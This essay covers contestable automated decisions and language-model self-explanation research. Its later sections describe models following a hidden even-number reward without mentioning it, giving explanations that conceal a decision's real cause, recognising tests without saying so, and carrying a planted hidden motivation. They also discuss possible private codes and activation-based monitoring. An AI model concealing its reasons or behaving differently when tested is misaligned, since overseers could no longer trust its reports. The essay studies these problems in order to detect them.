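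The intuitions can also be wrong. A lender may rightly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can sign a contract. Very high incomes sometimes come from irregular self-employment, so a higher income doesn't always make repayment more likely. Most models make some errors. Finding one is a reason to look more closely at a decision, but it is seldom enough to reverse it.

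### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence as grounds for reversing a decision.

Wrong data is the most straightforward ground for contesting a flag. If the person can prove that a recorded fact is false, and the model gives a different answer with the true one, the institution should change the decision, because it could refuse only by doubting the model it relies on. To use this ground, people need to see the data held about them and test corrected values, which Freiesleben and colleagues call what-if access.

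Missing evidence is a fact that the model doesn't consider but that would change the decision, such as the applicant's hospital stay, or the drafts that show a student accused of cheating wrote their own essay. In principle, a decision should rest on all the available evidence, but a lender usually has no model that includes hospital stays. The applicant therefore has to argue that repayment is likely enough given the stay, and the two sides end up negotiating.

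Disagreement between equally good models is the most unusual ground. Developers make many choices that the data don't settle, such as the random numbers with which training begins. Suppose a lender trains ten models in equally defensible ways, and three would grant the loan while seven would refuse it. If granting it is correct, seven models are wrong. If refusing is correct, three are wrong. Whichever is right, a model picked from the ten at random had at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about this applicant:

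min(3/10, 7/10) = 0.3

This ground is weaker than the other two. Most of the models still produce a refusal, and applicants close to the threshold will often find some that don't. A lender that reversed every such refusal would in effect lower its threshold. Disagreement among the models seems to be a better reason for a person to review the case, especially when the models split almost evenly.

A welfare claimant would mostly need the first two grounds. The agency may have recorded an old address or counted another person's earnings, or it may not know that a deposit was a gift. A claimant can find either kind of mistake in a list of the factors that raised the score only by recognizing a factor as false.

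### Enough to open a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence strong enough to overturn a decision from evidence strong enough to trigger a review. They define contestability by the lower standard, so a challenge initially has to show only a serious possibility of error.

Counterfactuals do better by this standard, especially when the complaint is discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. A rejected job applicant who learns that they would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, has good reason to demand a review. Huang and Grote think this holds even if another, smaller change would also have led to an interview.

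Usually the evidence needs more interpretation. Huang and Grote discuss the case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. An automated screening that included a personality test rejected him for low-skill service jobs. Knowing that a better test result would have got him an interview was not enough to contest the rejection. He also had to show that his illness had affected the result and that it didn't matter for the work.

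Counterfactuals are a poor way to find wrong data. In another of their examples, Aisha can't get a mortgage because the bank has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. She would notice the error if the bank sent her a counterfactual naming a ratio she already meets, but it might send one about her savings instead. Asking her to check her record would be easier and more reliable.

The number of possible counterfactuals is a further problem. A model might reject a woman of color who would have succeeded as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not have changed the decision. Checking for discrimination on two characteristics therefore takes three counterfactuals, and checking five takes 31, even if each characteristic has only one alternative. The institution also chooses which counterfactuals to disclose.

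Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, several times, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. This fits what the counselors in Schmude and colleagues' design study wanted. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information. A fraud detection agency would also worry that people could use the answers to avoid detection.

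Huang and Grote assume for simplicity that the model decides alone. When an investigator decides after seeing a flag, the claimant also has to find out how the investigator interpreted it. The model may have been wrong without affecting the result, or the investigator may have misused a reasonable score.

### A reason, an objection and a reply

In all these proposals, the person gathers evidence and an official judges it. Researchers in computational argumentation want the system itself to respond. This branch of AI represents information as arguments that attack or support each other, and uses fixed rules to work out which to accept.

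Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* that a contestable system must be able to explain itself, exchange arguments with whoever objects, and revise its decisions when an objection succeeds. The objector has to give reasons. In their example, a lender grants loans only to people in continuous employment, and a rule excludes anyone who has taken a career break. A feature attribution would show a refused applicant that the break counted against them. If they saw the rule, they could object that it penalizes parents who took leave, and the lender could then add an exception.

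A small invented case shows how the calculation works. A welfare agency refuses to renew a claimant's benefit, and the two sides put forward these arguments in turn:

- A, the agency's reason: two large deposits in the claimant's account are undeclared income, so the agency should refuse.
- B, the claimant's objection, which attacks A: the deposits were a sister repaying a loan.
- C, the agency's reply, which attacks B: the claimant's file contains no sign of any loan.
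- D, the claimant's answer, which attacks C: a bank statement shows the money going to the sister a year earlier.

Under a simple rule, an argument stands if every argument that attacks it falls, and it falls if any argument that attacks it stands. After the agency's reply, nothing attacks C, so C stands, B falls, and A stands, and the agency refuses to renew the benefit. Once the claimant adds the bank statement, D stands, C falls, B stands, and A falls, so the agency should renew it.

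Some systems calculate degrees of strength instead. Each argument starts with a score of its own between 0 and 1, and attacks reduce it. When an argument has a single attacker and no supporters, a widely used method called DF-QuAD gives:

strength = own score × (1 − strength of the attacker)

Suppose the four arguments have their own scores of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the agency refuses if the final strength of A is above 0.5. The strengths change as the exchange goes on:

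| Latest step | A (reason) | B (objection) | C (reply) | D (bank statement) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency gives its reason | 0.80 | | | | Refuse |
| Claimant objects | 0.24 | 0.70 | | | Renew |
| Agency replies | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.60 | | Refuse |
| Claimant adds the statement | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.90 | Renew |

The last row starts with the bank statement and works back. C falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06, so B recovers to 0.7 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.66, and A drops to 0.8 × (1 − 0.66) = 0.27.

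The result depends heavily on who sets the starting scores. If the objection about the loan had started at 0.3 instead of 0.7, it would end at 0.28 and the agency's reason at 0.57. The agency would refuse the benefit even though the claimant had answered its only reply. The simple rule avoids this problem, but it treats a rumor and a bank statement as equally strong attacks.

### Who has to justify what

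Formal rules can also determine who has to give a reason first. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes contestation as a dialogue between the person affected and a representative of the institution. The representative may begin with a claim, for example that a loan should be rejected, without giving a reason. The applicant can dispute it just by asserting the opposite, which amounts to asking why, and the representative then has to give a reason. In Huang and Grote's account, by contrast, the person affected has to find the error.

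The representative and the applicant then take turns answering each other's arguments, and whoever can't come up with a strong enough reply loses the appeal. If the representative says that the applicant can't have a youth loan because they are over 18, the applicant might reply that they qualify for an exception because they are under 25 and unemployed. An identity card showing that the applicant is 26 would defeat that reply. Dignum and colleagues generally treat bare assertions as the weakest arguments and those based directly on the system's input data as the strongest, though even these can contain mistakes.

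They also distinguish an explanation from a justification. Telling an applicant that their age counted against them explains a refusal, but it doesn't show that the law allows the lender to use age that way. The lender would have to connect the use of age to a legitimate policy, such as requiring the loan to end before the borrower retires.

A loan applicant might argue that the decision is unfair, that the lender got a fact wrong or applied the wrong rule, or that it approved someone in the same position. Software can evaluate such arguments only if the institution decides in advance which kinds it accepts. Dignum and colleagues point out that people could also challenge this list. A welfare agency might, for instance, accept arguments about wrong data but exclude all arguments about fairness.

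### Systems that recalculate after an objection

Parts of this already exist as software. Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype that arbitrates such dialogues. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web application in which a language model generates arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. Users can change the scores, add arguments or type an objection in a chat, and the application recalculates its verdict. The paper reports no tests with users. Anyone who can change the scores can get the verdict they want, so an agency would still need somebody to decide which changes to accept.

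In ArgLLM-App, an objection affects only the question at hand. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents ArgEval, a system in which a user's corrections carry over to later cases. A language model reads policy documents and draws up general arguments for and against each possible decision, and the conditions under which each argument applies. For a particular case, the system drops the arguments whose conditions aren't met and calculates the strength of the rest. If a user corrects a general argument, the change affects everyone to whom that argument applies.

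A test of ArgEval on treatment recommendations for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor, used four clinical guidelines, nine treatments and 360 invented patients. An oncologist helped set the rules that determined the right answers. The best version of ArgEval matched 88 percent of those answers, about the same as a language model working alone. Other versions did much worse, and one matched only 44 percent, because a mistake in the general arguments affects every patient. In a case study, correcting the arguments after a single case substantially improved the system's performance.

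The same property would help claimants who never complain. If one person's objection led a welfare agency to add a rule that a repaid loan isn't income, the system would apply that rule to later claimants too. A mistaken correction would also affect them, so the agency would have to test each correction first, as a lender would test a retrained credit model.

Argumentation systems, like outputs built for checking, suit decisions that apply written rules. A fraud score built from statistical patterns contains no arguments to challenge. An agency could still use argumentation after the flag to decide whether the household broke a rule, but this would not change how the agency chooses whom to investigate.

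### What people find fair

Schmude and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yurrita and others in which explanations made participants feel better informed and ways to contest decisions made the procedure seem fairer. Explanations alone didn't lead participants to question the decision process as a whole. In a 2024 study by VanNostrand and others, however, counterfactual explanations led people to challenge the system, because the explanations revealed inconsistencies in how it worked.

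People may also struggle to imagine how they could contest a system. When Alfrink and colleagues ran design workshops on ways to contest algorithmic decisions, participants often proposed features that were closer to explanations.

A procedure that seems fair doesn't necessarily correct mistakes. An agency could improve its reputation with an appeal form that never changes a decision, and a survey of claimants' impressions might not reveal the problem. A better measure would compare the number of mistaken decisions with how many of them claimants challenged and how many the agency reversed.

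In their 2022 framework, Alfrink and colleagues treat contestability as something to design into a system from the start. As Leofante and colleagues summarize it, developers should build in safeguards, collect feedback from users, check quality, reduce risks and let outsiders oversee the system. A representative could argue for people who can't argue their own case. Huang and Grote consider this too broad, because showing that a model is good enough to use takes different information from showing that it misjudged one person. Their distinction helps decide what to tell a claimant. But a claimant's complaint may be the first sign that the whole model is at fault, and the broader framework makes someone responsible for following it up.

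### Who pays for a challenge

Contesting a decision takes time, knowledge and sometimes money, and much of this burden falls on the person who may have been wronged. A developer has to show that a model is reliable on the whole, but under Huang and Grote's account the individual has to find the particular error. Someone whose benefit has stopped may have little time or money for this.

Institutions would also have to train several models to measure disagreement, answer people's what-if questions and read the new evidence they send in, and they would risk exposing their trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that this could be a burden, but reply that the legal right to contest is empty without such information, and that an institution that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

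If one in ten of the 100,000 flagged French households contested its flag, and each case took a counselor three hours (both figures are guesses), the work would take 30,000 hours a year, or about 19 full-time counselors. If charities or local councils employed these counselors, the agency would save money by flagging carelessly, since others would pay to correct its mistakes. Charging the agency for successful challenges would give it a reason to flag more carefully.

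Software could make a fraud flag easier to contest. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that a system that explains a decision could also tell claimants about deadlines, required steps and useful evidence, which would help those who can't afford a lawyer. It would have to avoid giving legal advice, which can be hard to distinguish from information. Its explanations would also have to give the agency's real reasons, because an agency might otherwise use them to discourage appeals. An independent organization running the tool would have less reason to discourage appeals, but it would still depend on the agency for accurate information.

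Claimants who contest a flag together share the burden. For *Two Means to an End Goal*, Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in AI regulation, who sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain and contest decisions and then advised an imaginary claimant flagged for fraud. From the interviews, the researchers distinguished individual from collective challenges, and court cases from other channels. Courts couldn't hear every complaint, so most will go through the agency's own procedures. Discrimination is easier to find across many cases than in one, and in October 2024 civil society organizations publicly accused the French system of discriminating.

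The experts also warned that explaining and contesting decisions achieves little if the policy behind a system is flawed. A household can get its benefit restored by proving that its deposits were a repaid loan, but it can't use that proof to argue that the agency should spend less on looking for fraud and more on helping people fill in the forms.

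## Asking a language model to explain itself

In the loan and admissions experiments, program code analyzed a separate model, and the chatbots put the results into words. A lender could instead give an applicant's whole file to a language model and let it recommend a decision. If an officer then asked for the reasons, the same model would supply them, with no separate calculation behind them. In experiments, such self-explanations have often helped others predict what a model will do, but they can leave out factors that influenced its answer. Researchers have therefore begun to translate models' internal activity into text to compare it with what the models write.

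### A model that teaches people about itself

In June 2025, five researchers at Google DeepMind proposed using a language model to teach people about itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) defines this approach, agentic interpretability, by three properties.

Besides answering questions, the model offers clarifications that nobody requested and suggests what to look at next. An officer who asks about one refusal might also learn that the model treats every gap in employment the same way.

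Understanding builds over many turns, so that the person can try out an idea, find that it is wrong and correct it.

Each side also forms a mental model of the other, an internal picture that it can reason with. The language model tracks what the person knows and has misunderstood, either through the conversation so far or in an explicit record, so that people don't have to keep reminding it, for instance, that they know nothing about string theory. The person forms a picture of how the language model behaves. Kim and colleagues value this picture for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use.

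The examples are hypothetical. One builds on earlier work in which researchers taught chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human. A conversational version could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability.

Some outside evidence supports the proposal's emphasis on exchange. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) describes a review by Hoffman of 34 explainable systems published between 2019 and 2021. Of seven kinds of explanation, interactive ones that adapt to the user contributed most to people's understanding, but the systems used them least.

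### Questioning a model while altering it

Kim and colleagues contrast their approach with "inspective" interpretability, in which researchers study a model's internal parts, for example by tracing which components combine to produce a certain behavior. Inspection usually produces something that others can examine, such as a diagram or a list of influential training examples. It is also meant to be complete, whereas a conversation covers only what comes up in it.

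Researchers can also disable a connection inside a model or strengthen a signal, then ask the model to explain what changed. Kim and colleagues call this "open-model surgery". Similarly, neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery to find out which functions an area of the brain supports.

Suppose researchers suspect that a lending model relies on applicants' neighborhoods. They weaken the part of the model that seems to carry this information, and the recommendation for one applicant changes from refusal to approval. If the model still attributes the original refusal entirely to missed payments, its explanation conflicts with this result. Kim and colleagues compare this to an interrogation in which the police can check each statement against physical evidence, and they expect a deceptive model to have difficulty keeping its explanations consistent.

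A contradiction would not prove deception, however. A model that simply had no information about its own workings could give the same wrong account.

### What a conversation can miss

Kim and colleagues think inspection may be better than their method for high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals. Their method depends on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one might hide the behavior people are looking for.

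Even a cooperative language model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Just as native speakers produce correct sentences without being able to state the rules of their grammar, a model may perform badly on long documents without being able to report it. What the model infers about the user can also change its behavior in unwanted ways. For example, if it infers that a loan officer dislikes risky loans, it might describe itself as stricter than it is with other people.

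Evaluation is difficult because the person is part of the method, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Each question affects the next answer, so two people who start with the same model and goal can have quite different conversations. This makes it hard to repeat a result or isolate its cause. As a partial remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people while developing a method, and having the model write a summary at the end that others can check.

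*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, January 2026) takes this point further. If a person's questions are part of the procedure, the interpretation depends on the path the conversation took. One officer might ask mostly about income and conclude that the lending model cares about income, while another might ask about addresses and worry about bias. An auditor could read in a transcript what each officer was told, but would still not know which account described the model.

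What students learn from a human teacher also depends on the path the lessons take, so schools give students the same exam. Researchers could similarly let many people talk to a model in their own way, then test them all on the same questions about its behavior. This would show whether the conversations generally teach people how the model behaves, but it would not make any single conversation reliable evidence.

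### When the explainer is the system explained

The central difficulty is faithfulness, or whether an explanation gives the real cause of a recommendation. Anyone who has the formula for the invented credit score can check the list of points, but a language model's explanation is another output of the model. Training rewards text that people find convincing and helpful, and nothing guarantees that the calculation producing the explanation has access to the one that produced the recommendation. Further questions produce more text of the same kind, so a long conversation can be detailed and consistent but still wrong about the cause.

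A small experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by Anthropic, shows that a model's answer can leave out what influenced it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, asked the model for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When the background instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, so anyone who read only its output would have had no clue to the reason. The researchers note that this behavior is sensitive to the exact prompt.

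Researchers can plant a reason like this and see whether the model admits to using it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that such tests lose their value as models improve, because the planted reasons stop influencing stronger models. Anthropic conceded in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) that it had no workable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

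### Predicting the model's next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from a different principle. If an explanation is faithful, somebody who has read it should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the procedure in two lines:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

Here x is the original input, y is the model's answer to it, and x′ is a related input. The predictor P, a person or another model, tries to guess the model's answer to x′, first without the explanation e and then with it. If the guesses made with e are right more often, the explanation contained useful information.

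Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The models answered yes-or-no questions about records from seven datasets, for example whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or had heart disease. The related inputs were other real records that differed in at most two facts. Five language models, some of which were also among the 18, acted as predictors on 7,000 pairs of records. Because some answers are easy to predict without help, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

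gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is the relative reduction in its error rate, 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent. The measured gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent, which correspond to increases in accuracy of 4 to 11 percentage points.

A model's own explanations also helped more than those of another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But a model may instead apply general rules of thumb and write those down, without any access to the particular calculation.

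Some explanations misled the predictors. After reading them, all five predictors guessed wrong in 7.7 percent of cases for GPT-5.2, 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15.1 percent for the smallest model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should stay on course and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. The principle sounded sensible, but the sex of the victims had evidently influenced the decision.

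This pattern was unusual, however. In the income task, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two records differed in education, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than hiding prejudice. An applicant would still need to know the real reason for a decision, whatever caused the misleading explanation.

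*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports that people benefit from self-explanations too. The study used general-knowledge questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and asked people to predict how a "robot" would answer a follow-up question, even if they thought its answer was wrong. Seeing the robot's explanation made their predictions more accurate.

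Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model gained less because it already predicted fairly well without them. It made little difference whether the explained model reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards. The predictors could apparently decline to guess, so part of the gain may come from guessing more often.

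The results are less encouraging for strange behavior. *Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) studied unusual responses and mistakes on open-ended prompts. Five predictors, from a small model to Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with explanations from two Qwen models than with the transcript alone. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves, their explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse. The trained models confidently named specific changes that would supposedly have altered their behavior, but they were often wrong.

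Mayne and colleagues' tasks resemble routine decisions on tidy records, where a model's general rules account for much of what it decides. But a loan officer overseeing a model is more likely to demand an explanation when a recommendation looks odd, and the evidence for self-explanations is weakest in those cases.

### Turning internal activity into text

One way to check a language model's explanation of itself is to compare it with what happened inside the model. As the model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which encode the information it is using but which people can't read directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for translating activations into sentences.

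The method uses three copies of a model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second turns an activation into a short text, and the third tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts the second and third copies to make this error as small as possible:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original activation, z is the text and R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The score is 0 if the rebuilt activations are no closer to the originals than the average activation is, and 1 if they match perfectly. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

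The training rewards a text for what another model can reconstruct from it, much as the prediction test rewards an explanation for what it lets somebody predict. The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

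Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the texts describe something that affects behavior. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the text for the end of the first line indicated a plan to finish with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching edits, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's internal state. The model's ending changed to match in about half the attempts. In the odd-number experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the text made the model give odd numbers more often. This method resembles open-model surgery, except that the researchers didn't ask the model to explain the change.

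The method has also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The translated activations suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led the researchers to training examples that paired English prompts with foreign-language replies.

The texts have also revealed suspicions that the model didn't state. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the texts contained signs in 16 percent of cases that it had recognized the test, though it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a common coding benchmark and below 1 percent in real conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but the signs became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if the measure works.

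In a harder test, Anthropic trained a model to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. AI agents without the translated activations identified the motivation less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools. An agent that could read them succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, which is much better but still low.

The texts can be wrong, too. One for the carrot couplet quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the prompt. Readers can catch such inventions by checking the prompt, but they can't easily check a false claim about the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several points in the text were more reliable. They therefore use the texts to form hypotheses and confirm them by other means. The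 method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation.

A person can read these texts but can't ask them a follow-up question. Other researchers have trained models, known as activation oracles, to answer questions about another model's activations, but this training requires examples for which somebody already knows the right answer. Anthropic has described "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviors it picked up during earlier training. Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that an improved version more reliably reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

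These tools have become more urgent as written reasoning has become less informative. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining neural networks and toward work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The company now monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

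A lender is less able than Anthropic to use these methods because they need access to a model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. Anthropic has released versions for several models that anyone can download, but a loan officer would still need an expert to interpret the results.

### A test for the conversation

Kim and colleagues suggest judging a conversation by whether the person can afterwards predict the model's behavior on new examples, but they didn't run such a test. Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, and Hong and Roth gave people one fixed explanation at a time. Mindlin and colleagues tested people before and after a dialogue, but the dialogue explained a separate predictive model, and the comparison group read a written report.

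A lender could test a conversation with its own language model in four steps:

1. Collect applications that nobody in the test has seen, and record the model's recommendation on each in a fresh conversation, so that its picture of a particular officer can't influence the answer.
2. Ask officers to predict the recommendations on half of these applications. They should predict what the model will do, whether or not they agree.
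3. Divide the officers at random. One group talks with the model about how it decides. Another spends the same time reading other applications with the model's recommendations and no explanations.
4. Ask everyone to predict the recommendations on the remaining applications, without access to the model.

The second group matters because people can learn a great deal from examples, and examples can't be unfaithful, since they simply record what the model did. Suppose the results are as follows:

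| Group | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked with the model | 60% | 76% |
| Read examples | 60% | 70% |

The officers who talked with the model improved by 16 points, but ten of those points were available from reading examples. The conversation itself added six:

(76 − 60) − (70 − 60) = 6

The choice of applications determines what the test can detect. If the model uses the applicant's neighborhood only in borderline cases, an officer who believes it looks only at missed payments will still predict most recommendations correctly. The test should include pairs of applications that are identical except for a fact the model's explanations leave out, and the lender should report the results for these pairs separately.

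A model could score high and still decide badly. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that refuses all requests that contain the word "bomb" and no others. The rule is poor, but an accurate explanation of it is useful because people then know when the model will refuse too much or too little. An officer who can predict that the model will refuse applicants with hospital stays knows which refusals to question.

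The test also can't rule out that a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, which the translated activations suggest some models do. The lender could repeat the test later on real applications to see whether the officers' predictions still hold.

Afroogh and colleagues would put less effort into explanation, arguing that people can rely on a system without understanding how it works if experts have verified its outputs. A lender can use past applications to measure how often its model is wrong, but a loan officer needs to know whether the model is likely to be wrong about a particular applicant. If officers who only read examples could predict this as well as those who talked with the model, the lender could hand out the examples and skip the conversations.
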